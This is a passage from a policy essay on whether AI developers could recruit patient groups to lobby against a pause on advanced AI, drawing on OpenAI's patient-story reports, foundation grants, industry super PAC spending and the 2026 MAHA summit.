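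Exceptions have not always grown. Congress halved the tax credit for orphan drugs in 2017, and the limit of 200,000 patients has not changed since the 1980s. Companies mostly found more ways to qualify under it.

A limit on computing power would loosen over time even if nobody lobbied to change it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and slightly less soon afterwards. Developers could then legally build it despite the Sanders bill's pause, unless the ban on precursor traits applied to it or officials lowered the threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring more biology models under the pause, which would give patient groups reason to object.

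Applying an exemption too broadly would also do more harm in AI than in drug policy. When a company wins orphan status for a drug that did not need it, patients and insurers pay too much. But a company that wins a medical exemption for a general model can also use that model to write software, hack computers or build a more powerful successor. The broadest exemption, for any model used in medicine, would be very hard to enforce because almost every general model can answer health questions.

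An exemption would be easier to defend if it named the permitted tools and let verified scientists use existing general models on systems that recorded their activity. Any new general model would need its own safety review, even if its developer promised to use it only for cancer. This would protect more medical research than the Sanders bill appears to, but patients would still give up whatever a stronger model might have found. Many might accept that for two years, but they would find it much harder if the period kept being extended or if a scientist they trusted could name the treatment they were waiting for.

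## How AI developers could enlist patient groups against regulation

An AI company that wanted to stop a pause would have good reason to look for patients waiting for a particular treatment and help them reach Congress. Drug companies did something similar for flibanserin by helping to pay for a campaign that women's groups joined. No AI developer appears to have supported a patient group in lobbying against limits on AI. But developers and their founders already give money to health charities, and OpenAI uses patients' stories to argue for the rules it wants.

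### What would count as enlistment

A developer enlists a patient group when it gives the group money or other help, and the group then campaigns for the developer's position on regulation more than it otherwise would have. The group may be sincere. For example, if a charity dislikes a bill but can only afford to write a letter, a developer that pays for the charity to hire a lobbyist has enlisted it.

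Ordinary philanthropy can look much like enlisting a patient group when seen from outside. A company may pay for a disease registry because it wants a cure, or wants people to like it, and ask for nothing in return. A developer and a patient group may also share an aim and argue for it separately. A fake grassroots campaign involves hardly any group to enlist, because the developer pays to create the appearance of public support.

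| | Money | Coordination | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Developer gives it | None on policy | Does not change |
| Shared aim | None needed | Little or none | Group reached it independently |
| Enlistment | Developer gives money or other help | Shared lobbyists, agreed messages or drafted testimony | New, or much louder, after the help began |
| Fake grassroots campaign | Nearly all from the developer | Developer writes the message | Many supporters barely know it |

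A change in a group's position is the strongest evidence of enlistment, but it has to be compared with changes among similar groups that received no funding. Suppose 40 patient groups get grants from AI developers and 40 similar groups do not, and four groups in each set initially oppose a pause. Two years later, 14 funded groups and nine unfunded groups oppose it. Ten funded groups have changed position, but so have five unfunded ones, perhaps because a pause bill came up for a vote. Only the extra five changes among funded groups would suggest enlistment, and only if the two sets were alike to begin with.

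Outsiders also need to know who paid. Lobbyists in Washington must file quarterly reports that list the bills they work on. They must also name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to direct it. A developer that ran a charity's lobbying should therefore appear in these reports, but one that gave the charity a general grant, or paid through a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret, probably would not.

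### The patients in OpenAI's policy papers

In January 2026 OpenAI published *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, a report that combines patients' stories with policy proposals. According to the report, more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and seven in ten of these conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours.

One of the patients is Rich Kaplan of Seattle, who has a rare disease that makes his blood clot. His insurer refused to pay for a treatment his doctor had recommended. Kaplan used ChatGPT to find studies and write a review of them to support his appeal, which he won in arbitration. Another story is about Ayrin Santoso, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her sight. Relatives blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother went to hospital and has recovered most of her vision.

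In the report, OpenAI asked governments to connect publicly funded medical data so that AI can learn from it, and to pay for more laboratories and clinical trials. It also wanted easier rules for AI medical devices that consumers use themselves. The FDA usually evaluates a device one disease at a time, but OpenAI considers it "neither feasible nor necessary" to test a general system on every disease it might encounter.

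OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) followed in April with a fuller set of proposals. It features Betsy Minium, who spent 31 years trying to find out what was wrong with her daughter Kali. The company Probably Genetic used OpenAI's technology to turn Minium's account of the symptoms into structured data and connect her with a suitable specialist. In less than a month, Kali had a confirmed diagnosis of Pitt-Hopkins syndrome, a rare genetic disorder.

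OpenAI uses the Miniums' story to argue that patients should be able to collect all their medical records and give them to an AI system. It wants every healthcare provider, including laboratories and pharmacies outside government programmes, to hand records over. Its other requests include:

- a ban on AI systems that pose as licensed clinicians;
- no blanket duty on doctors to tell patients each time they use AI;
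- "regulatory sandboxes", in which states relax some rules for a limited time so that clinics can test AI under supervision;
- clearer FDA guidance on which AI tools count as medical devices, and a way to approve general systems without separate evidence for every condition.

Many patient groups would probably welcome better access to records. They might be less happy about the disclosure rule, because patients may want to know when software helped choose their treatment. The request about FDA evidence is a new version of the argument over regulatory flexibility, with a software company in place of a drug company.

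OpenAI chose which patients' stories to include, so they are weak evidence for any of these changes. A person whom ChatGPT wrongly reassured would not appear in the report. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) describes research in which people often left out facts that a chatbot needed for a correct diagnosis, and got a mix of good and bad advice. OpenAI's April paper also cites a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for a drug that prevents HIV. Those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology were three times as likely to start the drug as those who did not. But people who choose to discuss the drug with a chatbot may already be more interested in taking it.

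Neither set of proposals concerns a pause or limits on model capabilities. The stories show how easily OpenAI can find sympathetic people, but not that it has enlisted a patient group, since Kaplan, Santoso and Minium appear as individuals. If a bill threatened the technology behind Kali Minium's diagnosis, her mother would be a powerful witness against it.

### Grants to health charities and researchers

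The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become one of the world's largest funders of medical research. In March 2026 its chair announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on medicine, jobs, community programmes and making society more resilient to AI. According to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), this includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to AI resilience.

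Most of the medical funding announced so far goes to researchers and health services. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes plans to grant six research institutions more than $100 million to study the causes of the disease, design drugs and look for better tests. Another $100 million goes to the Common Health Coalition, an alliance of health organisations. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* explains that the coalition will use AI to find people with hepatitis C who have dropped out of care, starting in four states. Doctors have been able to cure the disease for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans who have it remain untreated. The programme therefore depends much more on reaching patients than on building more powerful AI.

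A smaller programme, the People-First AI Fund, supports community groups. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. OpenAI's published list includes libraries, youth clubs, theatres and an orchestra, but very few organisations for people with a particular disease or disability. One is the Arc of Madison County, which serves people with intellectual disabilities in Alabama. Recipients may spend the money however they like, which leaves them free to ignore OpenAI's interests but also makes the spending hard to trace.

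Several health organisations received grants in a second round of $9.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Dollar For helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and the Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital looks for the genetic causes of rare diseases. Every Cure, the grantee closest to the campaigns for faster access, uses AI to score more than 55 million possible matches between about 3,000 approved drugs and some 18,500 diseases. Its founder, David Fajgenbaum, is a doctor who found an existing drug that controls his own rare disease.

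Every Cure does not depend on OpenAI. In February 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, promised it up to $76 million over three years, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). That is eight times the OpenAI Foundation's entire second round. Other patient groups also work on AI with public money. ARPA-H is paying the University of North Carolina to build a very large database of rare diseases, with patient organisations among the university's partners. Protecting its own work would be sufficient reason for any of these organisations to oppose a law that stopped its research.

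The foundation's grants do create a subtler conflict of interest. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares. A pause that made OpenAI less valuable could leave the foundation with less to give away, so charities that rely on it would have a financial reason to oppose a pause, even if nobody at OpenAI mentioned it.

Biohub, a research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has closer ties to patient groups. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, which develops AI, though Biohub is separate from Meta. Since 2019, Biohub's Rare As One programme has given money, training and scientific help to 94 patient-led organisations. Over half of them have launched clinical trials in their diseases, according to Biohub's *From patient communities to precision treatments*. The programme is accepting applications until 15 December 2026 and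 will introduce some groups to drug candidates that Every Cure has identified.

In return, Biohub openly seeks the patient data these groups collect, which it expects will improve its AI models. The data gives the groups some bargaining power, because a developer cannot easily replace a registry that families have built over many years. The exchange also gives both sides a reason to resist any law that would stop the models.

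In March 2026, NORD also announced a partnership with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers doctors' medical questions. *National Organization for Rare Disorders and OpenEvidence Partner* (NORD, 2026) describes summaries of rare diseases that AI will help compile and specialists will check. Wexler's *NORD teams with AI company to create rare disease resources* reports that the partners plan more than 3,000 summaries. The project is meant to inform doctors and families, and NORD's independence from its drug-company funders suggests that a partnership would not determine its position on a bill.

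Microsoft and Google have worked with patient organisations too. In 2018 Microsoft joined the drug company Shire and EURORDIS in a commission on diagnosing children sooner. Google worked with an ALS research nonprofit to record people with the disease and train its software to understand their speech. Both projects began years before Congress considered banning superintelligence, and both had an obvious medical purpose.

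### How the industry's political groups campaigned in 2026

AI companies and their investors have so far put much more effort into elections than into patient groups. They gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) uses official filings to show that it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

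Leading the Future, which Brockman funds, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI. But Brockman has signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, and OpenAI's executives have called for federal safety rules. Rozen (2026) points out this contrast in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival organisation, Public First Action, which wants stricter safety rules.

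In October 2025 Leading the Future's organisers launched a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to run policy advertisements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would push for federal rather than state regulation. Build American AI later claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced where these supporters came from. By early March 2026, Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta ads that invited people to leave their contact details. The ads were viewed 10 to 12 million times. If nearly all the names came from these ads, as Transformer thinks likely, each name cost about a dollar.

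The people on the list appear to be real, but they may not know what they joined. Some advertisements told them that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but a letter the group drafted for them to send to legislators asked for an end to "unnecessary regulations". Transformer compares the list with Stand With Crypto, a group the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded politicians and brought supporters to the Capitol, which made the industry's demands look like those of ordinary voters.

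Build American AI did not need patients to make its case. The advertisements that Transformer quotes urged people to help "beat China" and keep jobs in America, and none mentioned cures. In August the group turned to defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with about $50 million available, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). A separate $100 million campaign for Trump's AI policies also focused on China, data centres and state laws (MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*). The election advertisements often did not mention AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

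The technology industry knows how to use medical stories. In *AI in Action* (2024), the trade association TechNet promoted software that looks for early signs of pancreatic cancer and an eye scan that detects a protein linked to Alzheimer's with 80% accuracy. But if one in ten people screened had the protein, and the scan was right 80% of the time for people with and without it, fewer than a third of its positive results would be correct. A patient describing an early diagnosis would be far more persuasive than the 80% figure, and few listeners would think to ask about false alarms.

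### The summit of September 2026

The closest AI developers have come so far to enlisting patient groups involved Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the movement led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. MAHA is not a patient group, but it grew out of campaigns by parents and others who distrust drug and food companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both co-sponsored its summit in Washington on 29 September 2026. Perrone reported that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many spoke on panels alongside senior health officials. Goddard (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.’s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors* that sponsors could also attend a private dinner with the speakers.

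Two developers gave money, and Kennedy, the movement's leader, told the audience that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their doctors' advice. But he belongs to an administration that already supported AI, and there is no sign that the sponsors asked him to oppose regulation. The sponsorship looks more like buying access to officials than enlisting patients.

The summit also showed how such an alliance can go wrong, because developers had won over the movement's leader but not many of its followers. Robert Malone, a prominent figure in the movement and a critic of some vaccines, called the summit "classic pay-to-play" and complained that patients and patient advocates had no place there. Moms Across America, one of the best-known MAHA groups, is campaigning against data centres.

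### Why developers might succeed

A patient group and an AI company can sincerely want the same thing. Families who have waited decades for a diagnosis need little persuading that better AI would help, so a developer could enlist them without asking them to say anything they do not believe.

Many patient groups also need the money. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the first round of the People-First AI Fund, and only about 7% received a grant. In one New York congressional primary, the two rival AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored a state AI safety law. That sum would have covered the annual budgets of about 70 typical American patient groups, at nearly $300,000 each.

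Patients could also give the AI industry a sympathetic voice, which it lacks. As the public turned against AI, the industry's political groups became reluctant to spend money in close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Someone with ALS would get a much warmer hearing than an AI investor. As AI companies spend more on lobbyists, a trend described in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, they may come to see the value of such witnesses.

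### What stands in their way

The same unpopularity could put patient groups off. A charity that depends on public donations would risk losing donors if it sided with an industry that many of them distrust. Asking for a medical exemption would be less risky, because it would protect the charity's research without requiring it to defend AI companies.

Patients also have their own disputes over AI. OpenAI wants medical records to be shared more freely, while some European patient groups are campaigning for stronger protection of the same data. Kaplan used AI to overturn an insurer's refusal, but insurers use algorithms too. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, accusing it of relying on a faulty algorithm to cut off payment for nursing care. The company replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. A group whose members are fighting such refusals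 might want more regulation of AI in medicine, even if it opposed a pause in research.

Developers have also weakened their own case against regulation. Goddard quotes a Politico report that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently asked Washington to regulate them to stop AI from wiping out humanity. A patient who told Congress that any delay would lead to deaths would have to explain why the people building the technology wanted limits on it. The patient would have less to explain when opposing a particular rule, because a company can support federal safety tests and still oppose a pause or a state law. The company could ask patients to help only with that opposition.

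A developer may also decide to bypass patient groups and appeal directly to its users. TikTok tried this in March 2024, when it urged its American users to call Congress about a bill to force the sale of the app. Callers swamped congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. An appeal from ChatGPT to its users with cancer would be more moving, but it might strike legislators as even more manipulative. An established charity could make the same argument more credibly, provided it disclosed who was paying.

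### Patients who want stricter rules

Supporters of a pause can recruit patients too, and some people with a personal stake in cancer research, such as Emma Pierson, already want AI to slow down. If a pause campaign paid a patient group's costs and the group then endorsed a pause, that would be enlistment by the same definition, and legislators would have the same reasons to ask who funded the group and who drafted its testimony. A developer could also enlist patients to support regulation, for example if it thought strict safety rules would hurt its rivals more than itself.

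Campaigners for tighter rules also have witnesses as sympathetic as any patient. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for stronger protections. If developers brought dying patients to a hearing on a pause, their opponents could bring bereaved parents, and legislators would have to weigh the patients' hope of a cure against the parents' loss.
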